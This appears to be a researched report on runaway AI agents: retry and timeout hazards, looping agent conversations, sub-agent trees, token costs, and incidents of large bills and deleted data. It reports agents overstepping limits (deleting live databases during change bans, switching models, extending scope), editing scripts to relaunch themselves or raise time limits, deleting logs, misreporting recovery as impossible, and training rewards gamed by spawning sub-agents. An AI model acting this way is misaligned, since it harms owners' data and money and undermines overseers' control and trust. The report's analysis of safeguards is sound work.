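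These remedies work imperfectly for agents because they depend on the code recognising a retry. A client library can count its own retries against the budget, but when the model asks for the same search on its next turn, the library treats it as a new request with a fresh set of attempts. The scaffold would have to compare the call with earlier ones to recognise it as a retry.

### A timeout can hide a success

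Retrying is riskier when the action changes something. A scaffold usually waits a limited time for a reply to its request, then reports a timeout if none arrives. The request may have been lost, the service may have tried the action and failed, or the service may have completed the action but its confirmation arrived too late or not at all. The scaffold can't tell which of these happened. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that a timeout does not necessarily mean that the side effects haven't happened.

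The difference hardly matters for an idempotent action such as a read, but it matters a great deal for a payment. *Let's Try Again*, a post by the company Enigma, considers a bank transfer whose confirmation gets lost inside the bank's systems, and retrying it could drain the account. Whether a deletion is safe to repeat depends on how the request identifies its target. Deleting a file by name is idempotent because a repeat finds nothing to remove, but "delete the oldest backup" removes a different backup each time. Even deletion by name can do damage if someone has put a new file in the same place between attempts.

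Engineers handle the ambiguity with a token, a unique label that the client attaches to the request. The service performs the action only once for each token, however often the request arrives. Amazon's interface for starting virtual servers works this way. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* lists retrying without such protection as a common mistake. The danger is easy to overlook because the retries can happen in software beneath the agent. For example, the AWS library retries automatically after a read timeout, where the connection worked but no reply came.

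A token prevents duplicates only if every attempt uses the same one. A client library can reuse the token when it repeats its own request. But if the model receives a "request timed out" error and calls the payment tool again, a scaffold that creates a new token for each call will pay twice, even though the bank, the library and the scaffold have all worked as designed.

The agent's record of events also becomes misleading. Suppose the library agent tries four times to email the librarian, and the mail service delivers every message but all the confirmations get lost. The context then contains four timeouts, while the librarian has four emails. A model that relies on its context will conclude that the mail hasn't gone out and may try again. Checking the sent folder would be better, because repeating a read is safe. That check can also mislead briefly, since a change in a large system may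 take time to appear everywhere.

### Two agents that keep answering each other

An exchange between agents can go on forever without any error. Suppose a user's agent and the town library's agent each answer every email they receive. The user's agent asks about Saturday hours. The library's agent replies that the library closes at four and asks whether it can help with anything else. The user's agent thanks it and says no. The library's agent wishes it a pleasant weekend, the user's agent returns the wish, and the two keep replying to each other.

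Each agent, taken alone, behaves correctly. It reads a message, writes a polite reply and finishes, and its scaffold ends the run normally after a turn or two. The reply then starts a new run of the other agent. A cap of twenty turns per run never takes effect because every message resets the count to zero, and an error alarm doesn't go off because each run ends normally. The two agents that Shapira and colleagues set to answer each other were in much the same situation.

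If the two agents belong to different people, neither program has a loop in its code. The repetition exists only in the connection between them, so a scan of either project would not find it. Hou and colleagues could detect the 14 chats in their table because the agents in each chat belong to the same project. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can end a chat after a maximum number of turns or when a message passes a test, such as containing an agreed closing word. Only the turn limit guarantees that the chat ends, because a model may never write a message that passes the test.

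Agents that can delegate may also pass a task back and forth, each judging the other better suited to it. Hou and colleagues cite a report by users of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, that allowing agents to delegate led to an infinite loop.

Servers that call each other present a similar hazard, and Google's engineers advise against such calls. In their example, a server that receives a request meant for another server should tell the caller where to send it instead of passing it on. For agents, this would mean reporting to a coordinating program, which can count the exchanges, instead of writing to each other directly.

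Google also describes deadlines that pass down a chain of requests. If the first server allows 30 seconds and uses seven, the next one gets 23, and if that one uses four, the one after it gets 19. Agents could pass along the number of replies remaining in the same way. The library's agent would receive nine and return eight, and the conversation would end after a few more messages. Both scaffolds would have to pass on the number and enforce it, which is easier to arrange within one company than between agents run by strangers.

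## How does one agent come to start hundreds of others?

When an agent can start other agents, each new agent runs its own loop and can start more. Two agents that answer each other's emails can also go on forever, but their number stays at two.

### Starting an agent is a tool call

A model starts a sub-agent by requesting a tool, just as it does to search the web. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model calls a tool named "Agent" and writes a description of the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then starts a sub-agent with a fresh context containing the description, some standing instructions and a few facts about the project, but none of the parent's conversation. The sub-agent works through its own turns, and the parent receives only its final report.

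The sub-agent also gets most of its parent's tools. By default these include the Agent tool, so it can start sub-agents of its own. Claude Code withholds the Agent tool from sub-agents three layers below the main conversation, so they have to do the work themselves.

Some scaffolds let the model start sub-agents from a program it writes. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave a model a function that starts another copy of the same model on whatever task the first copy describes. The model can call this function from ordinary code, including inside a loop.

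*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent can start many others in a single step. Its example is a document of 536,000 tokens with 1,772 entries, each of which needs a separate judgment. The parent agent writes a script that creates one sub-agent per entry and runs the script through its command-line tool, so a single tool call starts 1,772 agents. If the parent requested each sub-agent in its own tool call, it would hit the model provider's cap on tool calls per turn. The paper presents the script approach as an advantage because the size of the job, rather than a fixed cap, determines the number of agents.

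### What the extra agents are for

Designers use sub-agents partly to keep an agent's context short. A sub-agent can read a huge log file in its own context and return a paragraph, so the parent's context grows only by that paragraph. Sub-agents can also work on independent parts of a job at the same time.

Lumer and colleagues tested their design on Oolong, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from all over a long text. On 199 questions about texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, it scored 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for a coding agent that also used GPT-5 but did not spawn sub-agents. They took the lower figure from an earlier study instead of rerunning that agent. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so spawning may not account for the whole difference. They did not measure what the GPT-5 runs cost.

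Gandhi and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models to delegate and compared them with the same models trained to work alone. Their main test is a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player has to make some items to make others. They also used DeepDive, whose questions take a chain of web searches to answer, and Oolong-Real, whose questions are about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions. The times in the table cover only problems that both versions solved or, for Oolong-Real, on which both scored some points.

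| Test | Score alone | Score with sub-agents | Time alone | Time with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 6.6 s | 8.8 s |
| Crafting, medium | 87% | 98% | 38.1 s | 20.9 s |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |
| Oolong-Real (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |

On the hard crafting problems, the agents together took 694 steps, compared with 252 for the single agent, but the group finished sooner because its agents worked in parallel. In the crafting game, 84% of the sub-agents ran at the same time as others. On DeepDive only 1.6% did, because each search depends on the answer to the previous one, and the sub-agents took 121 steps where the single agent took five. Delegation improved scores on every test, but it always took more work and only sometimes saved time.

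Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports figures from a commercial product. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation. Such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the benefit of sub-agents may therefore come from using more tokens, which gives designers who want better results a reason to allow more sub-agents.

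### Counting the agents in a tree

The first agent, its sub-agents and their sub-agents form a tree. If each agent starts *f* sub-agents, down to *d* levels below the first, the tree contains *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ᵈ sub-agents.

According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each agent may by default have five active sub-agents at a time, and sub-agents can nest to a depth of five. The main agent can therefore have five sub-agents, those five can have 25 between them, and the next three levels can hold 125, 625 and 3,125, for a total of 3,905. Four-fifths of them are at the bottom level, where OpenClaw removes the spawning tool. If each sub-agent used only 55,000 tokens, as in the ten-turn example at the start, the full tree would process about 215 million tokens.

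Small changes to the settings change this number a lot. With a maximum depth of two, the tree holds at most 30 sub-agents. With a depth of five and a fan-out of two, it holds at most 62. OpenClaw lets an owner raise the number of active sub-agents per parent to 20, which in theory allows a total of about 3.4 million. By default, however, no more than eight of a parent's sub-agents can run at once.

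The owner's credit, the provider's rate limits or the computer's memory would probably run out before an agent reached 3,905 sub-agents. In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw agents rarely gave themselves further work. The figure doesn't limit how many sub-agents an agent can start over time, because a sub-agent that finishes frees its place. If each sub-agent took a minute and the main agent replaced it immediately, the main agent would start 300 in an hour, with no more than five active at once and all of them one level below it.

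OpenClaw applies its limit to each parent separately. Claude Code limits the whole session to 20 sub-agents running at once by default, a limit Anthropic introduced in version 2.1.217. It doesn't limit the total number started over a session either.

A depth limit alone is a weak safeguard when a script starts sub-agents in a loop. Lumer and colleagues allow three levels by default, and their sub-agents can also write scripts that start more agents. If every agent at each level started a thousand others, three levels would hold more than a billion agents. No owner could pay for that many, so the money would run out before the depth limit stopped the growth.

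### When a tree stops growing by itself

A tree's reproduction number, *m*, is the average number of new agents that each agent starts. It is a better guide to whether the tree will keep growing than the limit in the settings, because agents don't always start as many sub-agents as the settings allow. Epidemiologists use the same idea for the number of people each infected person infects.

If each agent starts *m* others on average, the first starts *m*, those start *m*² in total, and so on, so the expected number of agents, including the first, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + …. If *m* is below one, each level is smaller on average than the one above it, and the total is 1/(1 − *m*). An average of 0.5 sub-agents per agent gives an expected total of two agents, and an average of 0.9 gives ten. If *m* is one or more, the sum grows without limit.

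| Average number of sub-agents per agent | Expected total after 5 levels | After 10 levels | After 20 levels | With no depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 | unlimited |
| 1.5 | 21 | 171 | 9,974 | unlimited |

If each agent starts 1.5 others on average, the tree has only about twenty helpers after five levels, and someone watching might think the job required that many. Nothing inside the tree slows its growth, so it continues until a depth limit, a budget or a person stops it.

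Individual runs can differ widely from these averages. Suppose each agent starts nine sub-agents one time in ten and otherwise none, so that *m* is 0.9. Nine jobs in ten then involve a single agent, and the rest involve 91 on average. Runs also vary when *m* is above one. If each agent starts three sub-agents half the time and none otherwise, *m* is 1.5, yet about 62% of trees die out by themselves. Three test runs would all end harmlessly nearly a quarter of the time, so a few good tests are weak evidence that the setup is safe.

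In practice, *m* also changes from level to level, because tasks get smaller as agents divide them. On Oolong-Real, Gandhi and colleagues allowed two levels of sub-agents, but nearly all successful runs used only one. The main agent split the transcript into chunks, and its sub-agents read them without delegating further. In the crafting game, harder problems produced deeper trees. The researchers capped depth at six during training, and when they raised the cap to twelve for the final tests, the model went deeper than it had in training. A model that divides work well keeps *m* below one near the bottom of the tree, but only if the sub-tasks really are smaller.

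### A task handed on whole

An agent given a hard task may pass the whole task to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs the same model with similar instructions and the same spawning tool, it has the same reasons to pass the task on. Each agent then starts exactly one more and waits for its report, so the chain doesn't die out by chance and no agent does the work.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, propose a rule against recursive spawning. LCM, or Lossless Context Management, is a memory system for agents that keeps every original message so the agent can look it up after a summary has replaced it. They built it into a coding agent called Volt. To start another sub-agent, a sub-agent in Volt must fill in two extra fields, one describing the work it is handing over and one describing the work it is keeping. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the program rejects the call and tells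 it to do the work itself.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that if each agent keeps part of its task and passes on the rest, each level has strictly less to do than the one above, so the chain has to end and needs no fixed depth limit. The argument is sound, but the chain can still be very long. Suppose a sub-agent has to find the Sunday opening hours of 40 libraries. If each agent keeps half of its list and passes on the rest, the chain ends after about six levels, but if each keeps only one library, it takes 40 levels.

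The rule also depends on what the model writes. A sub-agent could enter "check the result" as the work it is keeping and delegate the rest, and the next sub-agent could do the same. A program can easily detect an empty field, but judging whether the work has really been divided is much harder.

Ehrlich and Blackman exempt the main agent from the rule, so it can hand its whole task to a sub-agent once before the rule applies. They also exempt agents that split work into two or more parallel tasks, reasoning that siblings don't form a nested chain. But a sibling can split its own task again. The tree still ends if each sibling gets only part of the task, but if a vague description gives each one the whole task, the tree doubles at every level without triggering the rule.

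The Volt paper reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. The evaluation used Oolong questions, and on the longer texts Volt mostly relied on a separate tool that makes thousands of single model calls, which cannot start agents. The evaluation also included no comparison run with the rule switched off. Volt averaged 74.8 on Oolong, against 70.3 for Claude Code with the same main model, Claude Opus 4.6, but that difference reflects how the two programs handle long texts.

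### Fifty helpers for a simple question

Anthropic's engineers describe the opposite failure, in which an agent divides a task unnecessarily. Some early versions of their research system started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. Others searched the web endlessly for nonexistent sources, much like the library agent with its broken search. The engineers concluded that agents are poor at judging how much effort a question needs.

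Anthropic responded by adding guidance to the lead agent's prompt. A simple factual question should get one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison two to four sub-agents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten sub-agents with clearly divided duties. Anthropic says this helped prevent the system from putting too much effort into simple queries. The model can still ignore this guidance, however, so it does not guarantee a limit.

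Vague instructions also wasted sub-agents. At first the lead agent could give a sub-agent a task as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Such duplication merely wastes work if the sub-agents cannot start their own, but if they can, each copy of the task may grow into its own tree of agents.

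Training can also teach a model to start too many sub-agents. Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results and learns to repeat whatever earned the reward. An agent could earn up to one point for its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus of up to 0.4 that depended on the share of its sub-agents that succeeded.

In one comparison, the bonus grew with the number of successful sub-agents. If each success is worth 0.4, three trivial successes earn more than solving the actual task. The model learned to start many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary jobs. Their number and the time per training step rose out of control, and after 40 of the 50 training steps the success rate on the real tasks fell sharply. Training stayed stable under the original formula, which gives the full bonus for one successful sub-agent and nothing for extra ones.

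### No agent sees the whole tree

In OpenClaw, an agent receives reports only from its own sub-agents, combines them and reports to its parent. In Lumer and colleagues' design, the parent receives only the combined output of its script, and the sub-agents cannot contact one another. This separation keeps each agent's context uncluttered, but an agent deciding whether to start more sub-agents has no count of how many already exist.

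For example, a user asks which of a county's 40 libraries open on Sundays. The main agent divides the county into five regions and starts a sub-agent for each. Each sub-agent finds eight libraries in its region and starts five helpers to look them up. Each decision seems reasonable on its own, but the job now has 30 sub-agents, even though the county's website may list all the hours on one page. If one helper finds that page, it reports only to its own parent, so the other 24 keep searching.

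Small limits multiply from level to level, as layered retries do. In OpenClaw, every agent can stay within its limit of five while the tree grows to thousands of agents. Anthropic's lead agent in 2025 also could not redirect its sub-agents while it waited for them to finish, so it could detect that two of them were doing the same work only after both had finished.

A person may see more of the tree of agents than any agent in it. In a terminal, Claude Code shows nested sub-agents as a tree, with a count of descendants beside each row, but this only helps if someone is watching. The scaffold can keep a total more easily because every start passes through it, as long as agents have no other way to start sub-agents.

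### Code that starts itself

An early example of another way comes from the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that invents machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and writes a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the model edited the experiment script to issue a system command that started the script again. Python processes multiplied until a person had to step in. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the developers' informal account, in which the script kept calling itself and crashed.

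The new processes were copies of an experiment rather than agents, and none needed to call a language model. Each copy started the next, like a chain of agents passing on the same task. A command of this kind normally waits for the program it starts, so the earlier copies could not finish and piled up. Like Ash's two background scripts, the copies ran outside the agent's loop, so a limit on sub-agents would not have counted them.

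The developers called such edits "sneaky" attempts to run code for longer, and in another run the model did raise a time limit from two hours to four after an experiment hit it. The relaunch looks more like a misunderstanding. The model wrote that its change would start the next experiment automatically once the current one finished, but the scaffold was already doing that. The effect on the computer would have been the same whatever the reason for the edit.

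Lumer and colleagues' agents use a similar method on purpose, starting things by running a script that the model has written. A scaffold that counts only tool calls would count one call whether the script started a thousand agents or restarted itself a thousand times.

*The AI Scientist* recommends running such code in a strict sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the internet and storage. In another run, the model saved a copy of its results at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes the later system, specifies that generated code may interact with the operating system only by reading and writing files in the folder for its own run. If the scaffold enforces this restriction, a script can no longer issue the command that restarted the 2024 experiment.

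## What have runaway agents cost and destroyed?

People have blamed agents mainly for unexpected bills and deleted data. Repeated actions caused several of the bills, while most of the well-known deletions came from a single bad command. Some of the smaller losses have a named victim or a record of the charges, but reports of the largest are based on estimates, anonymous posts or second-hand accounts.

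### How the bill for a long run grows

Because the scaffold resends the whole context on every turn, the cost of a run grows much faster than its length. If each turn adds *t* tokens, the model has read *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* turns. At 2,000 new tokens a turn, a run of 200 turns reads about 40 million tokens, which costs about $160 at an example price of $4 per million. Doubling the run to 400 turns quadruples the cost to about $640. Reading makes up most of the bill for a long run, even though providers charge more per token for writing, because the model writes each answer once and rereads it on every later turn.

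Providers reduce this cost through caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 200-turn run costs $1.60 for the 400,000 tokens the model reads for the first time and about $16 for the 39.8 million it rereads. The total falls from $160 to less than $18. Doubling the run to 400 turns still raises the cost almost fourfold, to about $67, because most of the bill is for rereading.

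The discount applies only while the beginning of the context stays the same and requests follow one another closely, since providers keep cached work for a limited time. An agent stuck in a fast loop meets both conditions, so it gets the discount on nearly everything it reads. An agent that wakes every half hour may be charged the full price each time. An agent whose scaffold has just replaced its history with a summary may also be charged the full price, though its context is then much shorter.

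Summaries also stop the cost per turn from rising forever. Suppose a scaffold summarizes the context in 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. The average turn then reads about 110,000 tokens, which costs 44 cents without caching. At one turn every ten seconds, the agent would spend about $3,800 a day.

Ten agents that each run for 200 turns cost ten times as much as one. But dividing a single 200-turn job among ten agents can make it cheaper, because each context stays short. Ten runs of 20 turns read only 4.2 million tokens in total, which cost about $17 instead of $160. That figure applies if the ten agents need no more turns in total than one agent would, but in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, agents that delegated took many more steps.

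The saving also shrinks if sub-agents start with a long context. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, is a complaint that sub-agents receive a full copy of the parent's context. If a parent with a 200,000-token context starts five sub-agents this way, they read a million tokens before doing any work. The thread includes suggested settings that give sub-agents none of the parent's conversation by default and allow only two to be open at once.

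Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent Codex for 30 days at a cost of $1.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. The agents worked as intended, reviewing code changes, looking for security flaws and writing fixes. They made 7.6 million requests and processed 603 billion tokens, and OpenAI covered the bill as a research investment. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* gives the same total. That is about $430 per agent per day, or about $100 if Steinberger had switched off a faster, more expensive mode. At the higher rate, 100 agents doing nothing useful would waste about $43,000 a day.

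### A nine-day loop for pennies

A slow loop can cost almost nothing, as Shapira and colleagues found when they tried to make their OpenClaw agents loop. They made four attempts through the chat service Discord, prompted by a false alarm in which two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other. The agents' owner panicked and shut one of them down, but it turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

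Two of these were the file checks described earlier. In one, Ash stopped by itself after about three minutes, and in the other it left two endless scripts running. In the third attempt, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux saw its user ID on its own messages and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public for the two "copies" to compare. Ash correctly described the mistake in the chat but did nothing to stop it. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

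The researcher started the loop on the fourth attempt by telling each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question, and giving them a first topic, how agents should coordinate. The agents were still talking at least nine days later. By then they had designed a coordination protocol nobody had asked for, and Flux had set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

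The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 24 cents at $4 per million. This count probably leaves out most of the rereading, since even the ten-turn job at the start of this report read 55,000 tokens. But even if the agents had processed a hundred times as much, the bill would have been only $24. The cost was low because the exchange was slow. By the reported figures, each of Steinberger's agents processed 60,000 tokens in less than half a minute.

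These experiments are weak evidence about how often agents loop, because the researchers were trying to cause loops and had only a handful of agents. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such failures exist, not to estimate their rate. Only one of the four attempts led to a lasting conversation, and the agents in it were following their instructions. The scripts and the scheduled job may matter more in practice, because they can keep using the owner's server after everyone has forgotten the conversation that started them.

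### Bills that someone can vouch for

The journalist Albergotti (2026) describes in *AI makes mistakes, too* how he paid just under $500 for a Codex agent stuck in a loop. A software fault had erased his Codex chats shortly before he left for two weeks in Europe, and he asked Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent began reviewing the same data over and over on a computer at home. His internet connection was poor while he was away, so he didn't check on the agent. OpenAI charged him $5 whenever his credit ran out, more than 20 times on some days, until he noticed the charges.

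Albergotti knows what he paid, but his account of the cause comes from Codex, which had written the agent's prompt. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the prompt "too literally". A model's explanation of an agent's misbehavior is a guess unless the model can read a log of what happened. Albergotti asked for a refund through OpenAI's customer-service chatbot and did not get one.

Branden Jenkins, the head of the Atlanta software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on Claude in one weekend, Mint reported. His account bought more credit in steps of $1,000 without asking him, and he found out when he checked his phone. Jenkins said that some of the money went on agents that had drifted from their task, and that users can encourage this by continuing to chat. Nothing he described suggests that an agent kept repeating itself.

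*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports charges from a billing export. The user had divided a large image and video job among ten Codex sessions. One session used up its subscription allowance, then wrote scripts that continued the work through OpenAI's pay-per-use service. In a single day, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. The total bill for July was $812.47, although the user had set a spending limit of $600. This was not a runaway loop either, because the calls did the work the user had asked for. Codex's log showed none of them because the scripts made them outside the agent's loop, much as Ash's scripts ran outside its turns.

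All three accounts mention automatic payments. Prepaid credit is normally a crude spending limit, because the agent stops when the money runs out. Automatic top-ups remove that limit, and the owner may not notice until the charges appear on a card statement.

A runaway agent's largest cost can be the cloud servers it creates rather than its model use. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent with access to an Amazon cloud account. In May 2026 its operator told it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The agent planned to use five powerful servers for a job that a rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. When the deployment ran into errors, the agent repeatedly relaunched it. Creating a server is not idempotent, so each retry added more servers and load balancers. After about a day the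 bill had reached $6,531.30.

The DN42 case is a true runaway loop, and most of the cost came from the retries. The operator asked the network's members for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross identifies the operator only by a pseudonym and tells the story second-hand. Still, other people noticed the agent at the time, as it joined their chat channels and posted in their code registry. Some tried to confuse it into stopping, but it continued until the operator shut it down.

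### Larger sums with weaker evidence

Reports of bills above $10,000 are harder to check. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary, Mandiant. An agent that reconciled accounts at a large financial company, which Churchill does not name, encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent repeatedly tried to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. This cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

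That works out to more than $3 a call and more than four calls a second. At $4 per million tokens, $3 pays for roughly 800,000 tokens, so these cannot have been ordinary turns taken one after another by a single agent. The calls may have gone to expensive services other than a language model, or many may have run in parallel with very long contexts. A security company that investigates incidents is a better source than an anonymous post, but nobody outside can confirm the amount without the bill or the name of the company that was billed.

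The most widely repeated figure is $47,000. In the usual version, four agents built with LangChain were producing market research in November 2025. One of them, the Analyzer, wrote material, and another, the Verifier, kept asking for further analysis. The loop ran for 11 days before someone shut it down. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* traces the story to several online posts that appear to share one original author. PolicyLayer, which sells a product for controlling agents' tool calls, considers the figure genuine but could not find a named company or a conventional incident report, and it marks the case as only partly verified.

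The details don't fit together well. PolicyLayer gives weekly spending of $127, then $891, $6,240 and $18,400, followed by the shutdown at $47,000. Four weekly figures cannot fit into an 11-day loop unless spending had been rising before the loop began. The total is possible, at about $178 an hour for four agents, roughly two and a half times what Steinberger's agents cost per hour. The story may be true, but repeating it does not make it better evidence. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, say that spending caps can turn "a $47,000 incident into a $200 one", apparently with this case in mind.

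*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports a newer and larger claim. On July 10, 2026, a user asked Codex to check a product's interface. According to the user, the agent started 826 child tasks, switched to a more expensive model without asking, and extended the job to the product's servers, login system and release. The user put the cost at $78,000. If the account is accurate, this was uncontrolled fan-out of the kind described in the previous section, which doesn't require any single agent to repeat itself.

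The estimate works out to about $94 per task, which is not absurd, but the token counts are harder to believe. The user's local records showed about 147.9 billion tokens for just 104 tasks, a quarter of what Steinberger's hundred agents processed in a month. At Steinberger's average price, those tasks alone would have cost more than $300,000. The counters may have counted the same tokens several times, or caching may have made nearly all of them very cheap. According to the user, the agent had also deleted most of its logs, so nobody can reconstruct what it did, and the case rests on one person's estimate.

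An unexpected bill can have causes other than a loop. Cross also reports that OpenAI reset its users' Codex limits three times after abnormal credit consumption in June 2026. In September, the company began investigating overbilling in a service for running agents and promised refunds. A user whose credit dropped unexpectedly in those months may have had a runaway agent, a billing fault or a heavy workload.

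Legitimate spending has also risen fast enough to hide a loop. According to Cross, the median OpenAI researcher spent about $162 a day on tokens in July 2026 and more than $600 by mid-August, while the top tenth reportedly spent over $7,000. Albergotti's $500 would not stand out in such an account. People who pay their own bills are therefore probably more likely to discover and report loops than employees of large companies.

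### What the surveys count

Surveys suggest that unplanned agent costs are common in large companies, but the surveys cover much more than loops. In November, the IT services company Cognizant (2026) published a survey of 250 people who manage technology spending, all directors or above at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, in the United States, Britain or India. In the survey, which ran from August 27 to September 5, 97% said that an agent session in their organization had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36% said that this had materially affected their budget or operations.

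An agent that uses twice its estimated tokens to finish a difficult job has gone "beyond expected", and one such session at any time is enough for a company to count. Cognizant's description of a runaway session includes agents that repeat a failed step or call the same tool in a loop, but also agents that collect more data than a job requires. The 36% figure is more informative because it requires a real effect on the business, but it comes from about 90 respondents and has no dollar amounts attached. Cognizant also sells a platform for controlling AI costs, which the article promotes, so it benefits if readers think the problem is widespread.

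In Cognizant's survey, only 32% of organizations had an automatic breaker that stops an agent stuck repeating itself, the least common safeguard listed. Only 46% had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person should step in. Nearly three-quarters had gone over budget on AI, although Cognizant acknowledges that this does not prove runaway agents caused the overspending.

Counts of public incidents have the opposite weakness, because they include only failures that someone reported. StackGen, which sells a platform for running software systems, analyzed almost 180,000 public records and found that AI accounted for one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents, according to Channel Dive. It also found that AI incidents had increased sixfold in three years. Agents were involved in a far smaller share, with at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which they wiped data, deleted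 databases or destroyed live systems.

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data-security company Cyera, started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. They verified 344 as relevant to businesses, and in 188 of these an AI system had caused harm without any attacker. They found 65 cases of deleted data or code but only 19 of financial harm, which includes runaway bills and trading losses by agents. Reported cases jumped starting in December 2025, which the researchers link to companies giving coding agents more freedom to act unattended.

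Their three main categories add up to 218 cases, not the total of 188, perhaps because some cases fall into more than one. Their text gives 19 cases of financial harm and 65 of deletion, but their chart shows 10 and 69. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports before reviewing them by hand. They say the collection favors dramatic incidents. People are more likely to report a deleted database than $200 of wasted tokens, so the true ratio of financial losses to deletions is probably higher than 19 to 65.

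### One command is enough to delete a database

In April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 caused the year's best-known deletion, which did not involve repetition. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent then found a key for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume that held the live database and the latest backups.

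A cap on turns would not have helped, since the agent needed only one call. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said at first that the last recoverable backup was three months old and that customers had lost every reservation made since. Railway later recovered the deleted data, according to ITPro. The rental companies had to work without their bookings until then.

Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* collects similar cases from June 2025 to July 2026. Adversa AI sells security software for agents, but it describes each case in enough detail to distinguish single commands from repeated ones. The table adds PocketOS to those nine cases.

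| Agent and date | Loss | What the agent did | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, June 2025 | Everything on a developer's computer | Failed to delete some old files, then deleted far more | Partial |
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database of the company SaaStr | Deleted it during a ban on changes | Full |
| Claude Code, October 2025 | All of a developer's own files | One delete command that started at the top of the file system | None |
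| Gemini CLI, November 2025 | A folder of files, except one | Moved each file onto the previous one | None |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | A whole drive | One delete command with missing quotation marks | None |
| Cursor, December 2025 | About 70 files | Several commands, despite an instruction to run nothing | Partial |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | A Mac user's home folder | One delete command with a stray "~/" at the end | None |
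| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Part of AWS's live systems | Deleted an environment in order to rebuild it | Full |
| Cursor, April 2026 | PocketOS's database and backups | One call to the cloud provider | Full |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | Every table in a small project's live database | One database command aimed at the wrong target | Full |

None of the ten is a runaway loop as this report defines the term. In several of them, an ordinary program did the repeating. The delete command that Claude Code ran in October 2025 went through the whole file system and produced thousands of "permission denied" errors for protected folders, but the model requested it only once. The agent doesn't get another turn in which to notice the mistake until such a command finishes.

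Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is the closest example of an agent causing harm through repetition. A user asked it to reorganize a folder. It failed to create a new folder, assumed it had succeeded, and tried to move the files there. On that system, moving a file to a missing folder renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before and only the last survived. The agent never checked the result and stopped only when it ran out of files.

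Two of the cases remain disputed or unclear. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro decided to delete and rebuild a live environment, which took down an AWS cost-tracking service in one Chinese region for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In the SaaStr case, the Replit agent told its user that recovery was impossible, but he tried a rollback and it worked. The agent also filled a database with invented people, 4,000 of them according to the headlines in the AI Incident Database.

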